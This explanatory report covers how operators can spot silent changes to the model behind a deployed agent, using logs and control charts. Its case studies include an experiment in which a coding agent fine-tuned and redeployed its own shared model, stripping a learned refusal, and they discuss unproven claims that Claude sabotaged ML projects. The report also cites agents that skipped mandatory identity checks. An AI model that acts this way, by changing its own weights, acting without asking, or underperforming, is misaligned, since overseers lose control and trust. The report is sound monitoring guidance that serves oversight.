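# Detecting behavioural shifts when a deployed agent's underlying model is swapped

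## The agent, the model behind it and the monitoring problem

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment form, under the control of surrounding software. Many operators, the companies that deploy agents, use a model over the internet that runs on the servers of another company, the provider, and pay by use. A provider can replace the model, alter it or send requests to a different one, and the model name in the operator's software may stay the same. A model swap is any such change that happens while the operator's own software stays the same.

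Swapping the underlying model matters more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent takes actions. After a swap, it may call different tools, take more steps, cost more, or attempt things it rarely attempted before. The operator usually cannot see the swap but has a record of what the agent did. Methods for detecting changes in such a record come largely from statistical quality control, which factories developed to notice when a machine had drifted.

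### One session, from request to result

Engineers call the software around the model the harness, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls what text reaches the model, which tools the model may call, how tool results come back, how the agent recovers from failures and when it stops.

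A session is one run of the agent on one task. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open-source project that sets common formats for software logs, gives a short example. A user asks about the weather in Paris. The harness sends the question to the model, together with standing instructions (the system prompt) and descriptions of the available tools. The model cannot look anything up itself, so it returns structured text that names a tool, `get_weather`, and the argument "Paris". The harness reads this text, checks that the agent has permission for the call, runs the tool, adds the result ("rainy, 57°F") to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The model then returns an ordinary sentence that answers the user, with a marker that it has finished.

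Even this session took two requests to the model, and a coding agent may repeat the same loop hundreds of times. The provider doesn't have to answer every request with the same model.

Each pass through the loop leaves a record. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, which are still in development, the entry for a model request can hold a session identifier, the model name the harness requested, the model name returned with the response, the number of input and output tokens (word fragments, the usual unit of billing), the reason the model stopped and the type of any error. For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the tool's name, a call identifier and the error type. Such records of what the agent did are its behavioural telemetry.

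The log omits the text of prompts and answers and the arguments and results of tool calls unless the operator opts in, because they are bulky and often sensitive. A log with only tool names shows that an agent called the refund tool but not the amount, so a refund over the agent's limit looks like any other unless the harness separately records that it blocked the call.

### Endpoints, versions and aliases

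The harness sends its requests to an endpoint, an address where a provider serves a model. Each request includes a model name, which can be a pinned version or an alias. The two look much alike, but a pinned version refers to one fixed snapshot of the model, while the provider can point an alias to a newer snapshot.

A model name's spelling does not reliably show whether it is a pinned version or an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` as a pinned version and `claude-sonnet-4-5` as an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that release. Anthropic dropped the dates starting with the next generation, and the undated `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a pinned version. OpenAI routes requests for `gpt-5.6` to `gpt-5.6-sol`, and its *Changelog* (2026) records a new snapshot behind `chat-latest` every month or two. Google updates its "latest" aliases with every release,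 after two weeks' notice by email, and says only that its stable models "usually don't change".

An operator who wants steady behaviour should therefore pin a version, as OpenAI's *API Overview* advises, and also run evaluations. Pinning prevents the most predictable kind of swap, but not others. Anthropic guarantees that a pinned name keeps the same weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change and shift its behaviour slightly. In September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded two of its models, whose names stayed the same.

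The operator cannot check any of this directly. The weights, the hardware and any text the provider adds to a request are all on the provider's machines, and the operator sees only the request it sent and the response it received. The log has a field for the model that produced the response, but the provider fills it in, so it does not prove which model ran. The field is still worth recording because it shows the swaps that a provider reports. Asking the provider may not help much either. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of four providers asked about suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

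### Four causes of changed behaviour

Suppose an agent answers customers of an online shop. It runs 1,000 sessions a day, and about 20 of them (2%) contain a tool call outside its permissions, such as a refund above its limit. The harness blocks the call and logs the attempt. One week, the daily count of such sessions rises to about 30. A model swap could explain the rise, but so could three other things.

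When an agent's behaviour shifts, the first possible cause to consider is a change in the model. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the provider behind an endpoint may train the model further, serve a quantized copy (with weights stored at lower precision, which is cheaper to run), switch to a lighter model at busy hours, or change the hardware and software that run it. Some providers also insert their own instructions. *AgentProv* (2026) audited nine endpoints reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and found hidden system prompts at some of them by counting tokens. Operators will find these changes hard to tell apart, and any of them can alter what the agent does, so it makes sense to count them all as changes of the model.

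The harness is the operator's own software, and it changes often. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that harness code evolves much faster than providers retrain models, and that an update can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. In the shop, someone may have shortened the system prompt and cut the line that states the refund limit. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test of 50 programming tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved one task (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. These counts are too small to trust the sixfold ratio, but the gap is a good reason not to blame the model first. A harness change is also the easiest cause to check if the log records the harness version. However, the harness usually contains the setting that selects the model, along with any rules that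 *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) calls model routing, so a colleague's edit to a configuration file can change the model without any action by the provider.

Tools change too. If the shop's order database starts timing out, the agent may try to get the same information through a tool it has no permission to use. Other companies run many of these tools and can change them without notice, just as a model provider can change its model.

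Finally, users may bring different tasks. In the week after Christmas, more customers want refunds for expensive items, so more sessions hit the limit even though no part of the system has changed. Of the four causes, this is the hardest to rule out from logs alone, and it is the main reason for also sending the model fixed test prompts.

The causes of a behavioural shift can combine, as when a model swap triggers the change and the agent's harness determines its form. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people who build software-engineering agents at 12 organisations. Interviewees described provider updates that changed an agent's performance even though the team had changed nothing. They also described harness rules, written to compensate for an older model's weaknesses, that held back a stronger successor.

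### An early alarm with few false ones

Sessions finish one at a time, and each adds one observation, which records whether the session contained a forbidden call. The distribution of these observations may change at some point, but nobody tells the operator whether or when this happens. The operator wants an alarm soon after a change and very few false alarms.

These two goals conflict because behaviour varies by chance. If the true rate stays at 2% and sessions are independent, the shop's daily count will fall between 12 and 29 on about 95% of days. A single day with 28 forbidden calls is therefore only weak evidence that the rate has changed.

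Quality control deals with this by dividing time into two periods. In the baseline period (Phase I), the operator estimates normal behaviour from past data, say four weeks of sessions. In the monitoring period (Phase II), each new observation updates a statistic, and an alarm goes off when the statistic crosses a limit. The statistic and its limit make up a control chart. The process is called "in control" as long as behaviour matches the baseline.

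That phrase can mislead, because the shop's agent counts as in control even while it attempts something forbidden 20 times a day, as it did in the baseline period. A chart shows whether behaviour has changed, not whether it is good. If a swap brought in a better model and the rate fell to 1%, a chart set to detect both increases and decreases would raise an alarm. If the old model had been misbehaving from the start, the chart would raise no alarm as long as the rate stayed the same.

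A chart's performance is measured by its average run length and its detection delay. The average run length is the mean number of observations until an alarm, which is the mean time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations, or the time, between a swap and the alarm it causes. The operator wants false alarms to be rare and the detection delay to be short. A very simple chart for the shop would raise an alarm on any day with 30 or more forbidden-call sessions. With the rate steady at 2%, it would give a false alarm about every 50 days on average. If a swap raised the rate to 3%, it would detect the change after about two days on average. Raising the limit to 35 would increase the average time between false alarms to about two years and the mean delay to five days. Better charts improve this trade-off, mainly by accumulating evidence over many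 days, but they can't eliminate it.

Much of the research on changed models starts from a simpler problem, a one-off comparison of two samples. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) frames this as testing whether a model is the same at two points in time, while trying to keep false positives, missed changes and cost low. This suits an operator who wants to know whether an endpoint still behaves as it did in March, but it does not carry over directly to daily monitoring. If the model has not changed, a test with a 5% chance of a false positive still produces one every 20 days on average when run daily, and more than one a day when run hourly. Separate daily tests also do not combine evidence across days, so they can easily miss a rise in the rate of some behaviour from 2% to 2.5% that would show up in several weeks of data.

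Chauvin and colleagues met this difficulty when they moved from the laboratory to live services. They used the statistic from their two-sample test to monitor 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, but set a far stricter rule for reporting a change. They compared the latest 24 samples with the previous 24 and reported a change only when the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They had no record of the true changes, so they could not measure how many the rule missed. Because the rule compares neighbouring windows, the difference also returns to normal two days after an abrupt swap, when both windows contain only samples taken after it. A chart that keeps its original baseline continues to collect evidence for as long as the new behaviour lasts.

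## How models have been swapped in practice

Since 2025, providers have rerouted requests to other models, deliberately weakened some answers and accidentally degraded others through serving errors. Some of these changes appeared in the log as a different model name, but others appeared only as odd behaviour, and one of these took the provider weeks to diagnose.

### Requests sent to a different model

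In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex for its coding agent, Codex. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity, a level that includes the ability to automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out, so it activated extra safeguards.

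One safeguard sends suspicious requests to an older model. A paying Codex user encountered it on 12 February and posted the evidence that day on a programmers' forum, in *Ask HN* (2026). The user had been working with the agent since the morning, and in the afternoon it suddenly became much slower and felt very different. The user turned on Codex's logs and found a response whose model field read `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. The same thing happened again later, even though the user had since verified their identity with OpenAI.

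According to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, OpenAI runs automated classifiers on each conversation and sends the whole request to GPT-5.2 when they find signs of suspicious activity. After repeated flags, OpenAI can reroute every request from an account until the user gains approval through the Trusted Access programme or the restriction lapses. Vaughan writes that Codex displays a notice of the switch and that the model field records it, but the forum user described the switch as silent.

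OpenAI says some users are wrongly flagged because its classifiers still need tuning. Its *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the classifiers may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work. Vaughan also collected reports of flags on other work, including one from a user who was only tidying up the interface code of their own project. Code that handles logins or cookies is a common trigger. Rerouting therefore affects some kinds of work more than others, and an operator whose agent edits login code could lose the newer model on those tasks.

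Operators who call OpenAI's models directly, without Codex, face different safeguards. For its most cyber-capable models, OpenAI returns an error with the code `cyber_policy`, sometimes in the middle of a response, and may temporarily suspend access. The suspension can cover the whole organisation if the operator has not given each end user a separate identifier. A burst of errors then appears in the log under the expected model name. But if the harness retries failed requests with another model, the operator's own software will swap the model.

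A provider can also redirect all requests for one model to another. In January 2026, Together AI, which hosts open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B and announced the change in its changelog. Judging by the names, the new model has 14 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. Even an operator who had pinned version 0.3 would have received the new model.

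### Weaker answers under the same name

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a system card, a report on the model's safety tests and safeguards. A passage that Willison (2026) quoted the next day described limits on requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Fable 5 openly passed risky cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model. It would still answer requests about frontier AI development itself, but less well, and the user would not see that the answers had been limited.

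According to the system card, Anthropic could modify the prompt, add steering vectors (numbers that shift the model's internal activity in a chosen direction) or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest unchanged. None of these methods changes the model's name. The system card disclosed the policy, but a user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the policy was the cause.

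Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The change was negligible for nearly every operator, but it could have been large for the few organisations affected. If they each sent an average amount of traffic, about 30% or more of their requests would have received weakened answers. They probably sent more than average, which would lower that percentage, but an operator still cannot determine its own exposure from a provider-wide figure.

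*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that AI researchers objected within hours. Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy on 10 June. It explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses, whereas invisible ones could be narrower and ready sooner, with very few false positives (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Under the new policy, flagged requests visibly fell back to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and direct requests to the API (the interface that operators' software uses) returned a reason for the refusal. Anthropic told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The new policy therefore made the intervention easy to log but may also have made it more common.

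The hidden limits lasted about two days, during which an operator's log would have contained the right model name and no error. Any signs of the limits would have been in the answers, or possibly in the token counts if Anthropic had added text to the prompt.

### Serving faults that lasted for weeks

People quickly learned of the Fable 5 limits because Anthropic had published them. Accidental changes are harder to find. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in the systems that served its Claude models in August and September 2025.

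The first began on 5 August, when a router started misrouting about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the problem far worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix by 18 September.

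The misrouting affected users unevenly, so two operators running identical agents on the same model could have seen quite different behaviour in August. The routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up requests probably went there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one misrouted message. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached the same model through other companies' cloud services, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

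On 25 August, Anthropic introduced two more bugs. One, a server misconfiguration, occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, which produced Thai or Chinese characters in English answers or syntax errors in code. It affected the Opus 4 and 4.1 models for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week. The other, a compiler bug, sometimes excluded the most probable token from consideration, so the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. It definitely affected Claude Haiku 3.5. If the logs kept the text of the answers, an operator could find stray Thai characters with a simple text search, but the compiler bug left no such pattern to search for.

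Users complained before Anthropic understood what was wrong. A notice that Willison (2025) copied on 9 September, five weeks after the first fault began, gave dates for two of the faults. The full explanation followed on 17 September. Privacy rules had kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in question, and Anthropic's own evaluations had missed the decline, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). An agent that repairs its mistakes still completes the task, so its success rate may hold steady while it takes more steps and makes more failed tool calls. Those counts are in the operator's log but not in the results of a test that scores only the final answer.

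In spring 2026, users again reported that Claude had got worse, but this time the models had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. These changes affected Claude Code and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit other companies use to build agents, but not the API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. It announced the change in the product and reversed it on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. The agent kept working with less and less memory of the reasons for its actions, and users noticed repetition and odd tool choices. From 16 to 20 April, the system prompt included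 a new instruction to keep text short. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop.

All three were harness changes, although operators who built agents on the toolkit had not written that part of the harness. The model name in the log would have been correct throughout. Logging the toolkit's version number and the effort setting sent with each request would have helped. The deletion bug also made requests miss the provider's cache, which stores recently processed text so that the provider can charge less for reusing it. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. A rise in uncached tokens would have pointed to the fault even if nobody had read any sessions.

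Companies other than Anthropic have had similar trouble. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

### An agent that replaced its own model

An operator can avoid a provider's silent changes by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but the agent may then be able to change the model. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from the AI security company Irregular, describes controlled experiments in which this happened, not an incident at a real company.

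The researchers used copies of one model to power both a coding agent and an application that translated plain English into kelp, a query language they had invented. The model had therefore never seen kelp, and the application scored 0% on test queries. The researchers told the coding agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly. They did not mention training, but the agent had access to the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new version.

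The coding agent traced the wrong outputs to the model that it shared with the application, fine-tuned that model and deployed the new version. The application and all future runs of the coding agent then used it. Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to weights and training tools, and less often when the application's code offered an obvious fix. They were also less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it.

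In further experiments, the researchers showed that a model updated in this way could memorise sensitive information and repeat it after losing access to the source, and that an update could remove a refusal the model had learned. Either change would affect every service that used the shared model and last until somebody restored the old weights. Nobody would have told the operator, and if the new weights replaced the old file under the same name, the model field would not change either. But a company that hosts its own model, unlike a provider's customers, can compute a checksum of the weights file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does, and log it each time the server loads the model.

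### Complaints without records

In late November 2026, some developers accused Claude of deliberately sabotaging their machine-learning projects. *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the first widely noticed post to 24 November. Three days later, a developer known as Astropulse compared a model trained under Claude's supervision for 24,000 steps with one trained under Gemini's for 4,000. Astropulse also said that Gemini, when asked to audit other projects, had found "active decisions" by Claude to slow down the developer's tools.

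Anthropic denied the charge through an employee, Edwin Arbus, who wrote on X that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work and that Claude makes mistakes which other agents can find. Arbus attributed some of the reports to the model being too cautious, and acknowledged June's hidden limits. The company had not issued a formal statement by 28 November.

The public evidence could not settle the matter. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, noted that it consisted of screenshots and hearsay, and that nobody seemed to have released full session records or a repeatable experiment. Some accusers had pressed Claude until it confessed, but a model will almost always apologise to an angry user, even for good work. According to Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026), after Xinya Du corrected one experiment, the gap shrank to 7%, which was not statistically significant, and the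 model had written about a quarter more code, not less.

Breunig's own, more mundane explanation is that current models make many decisions without asking. In Breunig's experiments, Claude would treat an offhand remark as an instruction and silently change several variables before the next run. GPT and GLM models caused similar trouble. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed the problem.

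A known limit could also have caused some of the disappointment. At the launch of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic said it had held back certain AI-research skills during training, so that the model performed at about the level of Claude Opus 5.5 in those areas. It said the training had not affected related skills, such as agentic coding and traditional machine-learning research, and that it did not alter those skills while serving the model. For a small set of AI-development topics, requests fell back openly to Claude Opus 5. A user with a failed training run cannot check Anthropic's claims about the related skills. A complete log would not reveal a model's intentions, but it would let the user answer narrower questions, such as whether Claude now edits more files per task than it did in October, under the same harness and on similar work. If it doesn't, the behaviour may still be bad, but it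 isn't new, and the user would see the same result if the limit had been in the model since its release.

### The returned model name as a first check

The cases differ in how much traffic they affected, how much behaviour changed and how long the change lasted. The last column gives the likely result of checking the model name in each response.

| Case | Share affected | Size of change | Persistence | Would the name show it? |
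|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex rerouting, February 2026 | From single requests to a whole account | Large: an older, weaker model | One request, or until OpenAI lifts the restriction | Yes |
| Together AI redirect, January 2026 | All requests for the old name | Large: a different model with twice the parameters | Standing redirect | Only if the provider returns the new name |
| Fable 5 hidden limits, June 2026 | About 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations | Unknown, and confined to AI development | About two days | No |
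| Claude routing bug, 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, then 16% in the worst hour | Small enough for evaluations to miss | About a month | No |
| Claude Code changes, spring 2026 | A different group of sessions for each change | 3% on one evaluation for the prompt change | 4 to 34 days | No |
| Self-modifying agent, experiments | Every service on the shared model | Large on the target task, with side effects | Until someone restores the old weights | Only if the new version has a new name |

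Checking the model name adds almost no overhead. For each request, the harness stores the model name requested and the name returned, and compares the pair with a list of expected pairs. The list is necessary because a request for an alias correctly returns the name of a dated snapshot. Any unexpected pair warrants an immediate alert, without a control chart. The operator should store the names for each request rather than once per session, since a classifier may reroute only one request in a session.

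A separate test request is a poor substitute. Vaughan gives a one-line command that sends Codex a trivial task and prints the model field of the reply. This would reveal an account-wide restriction, but it would miss the rerouting of individual requests, because that depends on their content and a trivial task contains nothing for the classifier to flag.

It also makes sense to log the harness version, the effort setting, and any error codes or refusal reasons. Error codes and refusal reasons show when a provider has blocked a request instead of rerouting it. Response times can help too, since slowness was one of the first things the Codex user noticed.

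An unexpected model name is strong evidence of a swap, but seeing the expected name is only weak evidence that nothing has changed. The field holds only what the provider reports, a gateway may rewrite it, and even an accurate name does not reveal a server fault or steering. In five of the table's six rows, the agent's behaviour changed but the name would or could have stayed the same. Names can also differ within one company for legitimate reasons. OpenAI notes that the model behind an alias for its cybersecurity models can change and depends on the access it has approved, so two teams that send the same name may get different models.

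## Choosing what to measure in an agent's logs

If the model name gives no sign of a swap, the operator has to look for one in the agent's behaviour. A day's log may hold tens of thousands of entries, but a control chart needs one number for each observation, so the operator has to choose what to measure. The choice matters because a swap can halve one measure and leave another unchanged, and every measure also changes for reasons unrelated to the model.

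### From log entries to one row per session

Suppose a customer of the online shop asks for a refund on a coat. The agent looks up the order, tries to refund more than its limit allows, gets an error when the harness blocks the call, refunds the permitted amount and writes a reply. The log holds four model requests and three tool calls. A short script can turn them into one row: three tool calls, two of them to the refund tool, one out-of-permission attempt, one error followed by a recovery, no refusal, 350 output tokens, a cost of two cents and a duration of 14 seconds. The row should also include facts the agent did not determine, such as the type of task, the start time and the harness version, because the operator needs them to rule out other causes of a change in behaviour.

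The shop's tools have informative names, but many coding agents do nearly everything through a single shell tool, so a log of tool names repeats the same name hundreds of times. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, wrote fixed rules that sort each command into one of ten kinds, such as searching, reading a file, changing a file or running tests. They applied the rules to 143,209 sessions from 125 combinations of model, harness and settings. They also had six language models label 500 actions. Where at least five agreed, the rules gave the same answer 82% of the time for the kind of action, but only 69% for the type of file change.

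Errors in classifying commands do little harm if their rate stays constant, because the chart is used only to detect change. But a new model may write commands in forms that the classification rules don't recognise, so the share of unrecognised commands is worth recording in its own column.

### What moves each measure

The table lists ten measures, the swaps most likely to move each one, and the other causes an operator would have to rule out.

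| Measure | Swaps likely to move it | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls to each tool | A different model family or generation | New tools or tool descriptions, different tasks |
| Order of calls | A model that checks its work at different points | A procedure written into the prompt, different tasks |
| Steps per session | A new generation, or a change in reasoning effort | The tool set, step limits, harder tasks |
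| Errors and recoveries | A weaker or quantized model, or a serving fault | A broken tool, stricter input checks |
| Refusals | Different safety training, or a new provider filter | Riskier requests, prompt wording |
| Requests for permission | A more or less cautious model | The harness's approval rules, higher stakes |
| Out-of-permission actions | A model that follows limits less reliably | New limits, a failing tool, larger refunds |
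| Output length | A wordier or terser model | Instructions about brevity, other languages |
| Cost | Any swap that changes steps, length or price | Price changes, caching, longer inputs |
| Latency | A model of another size, or other hardware | Busy hours, the network, slow tools |

The share of calls to each tool is the simplest of these measures, but it can be too coarse. Badertdinov and Golubev compared successive models in one harness on the same 110 programming tasks. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, the share of actions spent reading files fell only from 32% to 28%, but the share of those reads that used `sed -n`, a command that prints chosen lines of a file, rose from 7% to 59%. An operator who logged commands as well as tool names would have spotted this swap easily.

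A smaller change to a model may barely change tool shares. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) compared the mixes of actions taken by two differently trained versions of one model. It measured the distance between mixes on a scale from 0 bits (identical) to 1 bit (nothing in common). Within the same harness, the two versions were at most 0.003 bits apart. Moving either version to another harness shifted its mix by 0.17 to 0.35 bits, at least fifty times as much.

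The order of calls contains more information, but exact sequences vary too much to chart. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran two models three times on each of 100 synthetic finance cases. On average, 94–95% of runs reached the most common decision for their case, but only 67–69% followed the most common sequence of tool calls. When the arguments and results also had to match, agreement fell to 45–52%. Simple summaries of order are better to chart, such as how often the agent switches from one kind of action to another, or whether it runs a test after its last edit. Badertdinov and Golubev tried to recognise 111 configurations from their behaviour on different code repositories. They identified 63% correctly using four measures based on action frequencies, and 85% after adding four measures of sequence and checking, although differences in the tasks may have helped.

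The number of steps per session can change a lot when the model is swapped. In the same 110-task comparison, GPT-5.5 averaged 24.2 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.8. But Opus 4.6 averaged 47.2 and Opus 5 averaged 47.6, so a swap between those two would barely have changed the average. The count can also change when the model stays the same. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from medium to the highest setting increased its average from 24.2 actions to 43.4. The harness matters as much. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one model's median session fell from 47 actions to 31 when it had only a shell instead of the full set of tools. Many deployed agents also have little room for such changes, since 68% of those studied in *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) take at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

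Errors are more useful when the log separates them by type and by tool. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that changing the harness often shifts the type of failure instead of raising or lowering all failures together, and a single error rate would hide such a shift. Badly formed arguments across many tools suggest a problem in the model or the code that parses its output, while errors from one tool suggest a problem in that tool. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested 59 published tools over eleven weeks and found that seven had changed their responses even though their version numbers were pinned. Recoveries from errors need to be counted separately because they can mask a decline, as they helped to do in Anthropic's own evaluations in 2025.

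For refusals and requests for permission, *RADE* (2026) sorts outcomes into types, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. It then measures the share of requests for which the outcome differs between two versions of a system. Both versions must receive the same requests. In live traffic the requests differ, so the operator can compare only the overall share of each outcome, and opposite changes can cancel. If a new model refuses ten kinds of request that the old one accepted, and accepts ten equally common kinds that the old one refused, the refusal rate stays the same. The log should also separate refusals the provider's filter returns as an error code from those the model writes as text. A keyword search tuned to the old model's phrasing may miss the new model's refusals.

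Operators often care most about actions outside the agent's permissions. The harness should count attempts, including those it blocks, because a well-protected agent may have no successful ones. It should also count required calls that the agent skipped. *One Step at a Time* (2026) found that, on a benchmark modelled on banks' identity checks, agents ran none of the prescribed verification tools for 31–49% of their correct answers. An agent's success rate might therefore hardly change if it stopped checking identities altogether.

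Output length, cost and latency are in almost every log already. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists the distribution of output length among the main indicators of a silent model change. Different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, so it makes sense to log length in characters as well.

Latency can be a strong indicator of which model an agent is using under controlled conditions. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolls and pauses of web-browsing agents built on 14 models. Their classifier identified the most recognisable model with an F1 score of 96%, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, and timing was its most useful evidence. Random delays between actions sharply reduced its accuracy. After retraining on delayed sessions, it largely recovered by relying more on what the agents did.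 Similar delays appear in an operator's log whenever the provider is busy, so latency works better as supporting evidence than as the main measure. Even then, it is useful only if the log separates time spent waiting for the model from time spent waiting for tools.

### Calls, sessions and days

The operator also has to decide what counts as one observation. Treating each call as an observation gives the most data soonest, but calls within a session depend on each other because they share a task, a customer and a conversation, and each call affects the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which collected 60,000 runs of coding agents, found that repeated runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text and that small differences grow into different strategies. If the shop's agent misreads an order number at the start, six failed calls may follow, and these are closer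 to one piece of evidence than to six.

Ignoring the correlation between calls in the same session makes a chart raise far too many alarms. Suppose the shop's 1,000 daily sessions contain eight tool calls each, and 40% of the 8,000 calls are order lookups. If the calls were independent, the standard error of the daily share would be √(0.4 × 0.6 / 8,000), or about 0.55 percentage points. With *m* calls per session and a correlation of ρ between any two calls in a session, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.1 and the standard error is 0.96 points. A chart with limits at three standard errors should give a false alarm about once a year, but if the operator uses 0.55 points instead of 0.96, it will give one about every 11 days.

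The usual remedy is to make the session the unit, so the script calculates the share of lookups within each session and the chart uses those shares. This also stops one runaway session of 400 calls from counting as much as 50 ordinary ones. A single session is weak evidence, however, so the chart has to accumulate evidence over many sessions. Across four sets of web tasks, Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier scored an average of only 0.27 after ten events and 0.72 after a hundred.

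Sessions can depend on each other too, particularly when they repeat the same task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two search agents 64 times on each question of a benchmark for general assistants. Differences between questions accounted for 30% to 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the agent and the difficulty level, and inconsistency on the same question accounted for the rest. For *n* tasks with *T* runs each, the variance of the average is σ_b²/*n* + σ_w²/(*nT*), where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of one task. More runs per task reduce only the second term. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs spread over ten. An operator whose traffic comes mostly from ten customers' scheduled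 jobs therefore has less information than it would from the same number of sessions on more varied tasks. If the same jobs recur every day, the differences between them cancel out when the operator compares days, until a customer adds or drops a job.

Measuring only finished sessions can also bias the comparison. In the first hours after a swap, the new model's only finished sessions are short ones, so the average number of steps per session may seem to fall even if it has risen. Comparing sessions at a fixed age, such as by the number of steps in the first ten minutes, avoids this.

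Grouping log data by hour or day suits measures that exist only as totals, such as a bill, and smooths out brief disturbances that affect many sessions at once. However, a daily chart cannot show the effect of a morning swap until the evening. Hourly charts show it sooner but need an adjustment for the time of day. Model names and error codes still need checking request by request.

### Separating a swap from a change in tasks

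In the shop, 20 of 1,000 daily sessions normally contain a forbidden call. Suppose 200 sessions are refund requests, 8% of which contain a forbidden call, and 800 are other questions, 0.5% of which do. The table compares a normal day with two days on which 30 sessions contain one.

| | Normal day | After Christmas | After a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund sessions, and share with a forbidden call | 200, 8% | 330, 8% | 200, 13% |
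| Other sessions, and share with a forbidden call | 800, 0.5% | 670, 0.5% | 800, 0.5% |
| Sessions with a forbidden call | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Number expected from the mix of tasks | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | +10 |

An operator cannot distinguish the last two columns from a chart of the total. One solution is to stratify, keeping a separate chart for each type of task. After Christmas, the rate of forbidden calls in refund sessions stays at 8% and neither chart moves. After the swap, the refund chart shows 26 forbidden calls where the operator expected 16. That is 2.6 standard deviations above normal, compared with 2.3 for the total, because the refund chart leaves out the random variation of 800 sessions that the swap did not affect. Neither figure would be conclusive after one day, but the excess would recur every day.

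Stratifying works for a handful of task types. With fifty, most charts would have too little data, and each would add false alarms. The operator can instead fit a statistical model to the baseline period, use it to predict each session's behaviour from the facts of its task, and chart the residual, the observed value minus the predicted one. If the model gives a refund session an 8% chance of a forbidden call, the residual is +0.92 when the call occurs and −0.08 when it does not. Residuals average zero while the agent behaves as before, whatever the mix of tasks. Badertdinov and Golubev used a similar adjustment when they matched 16 configurations across five programming languages. They subtracted each task's average from every measure before comparing agents, and picked the right configuration 90% of the time.

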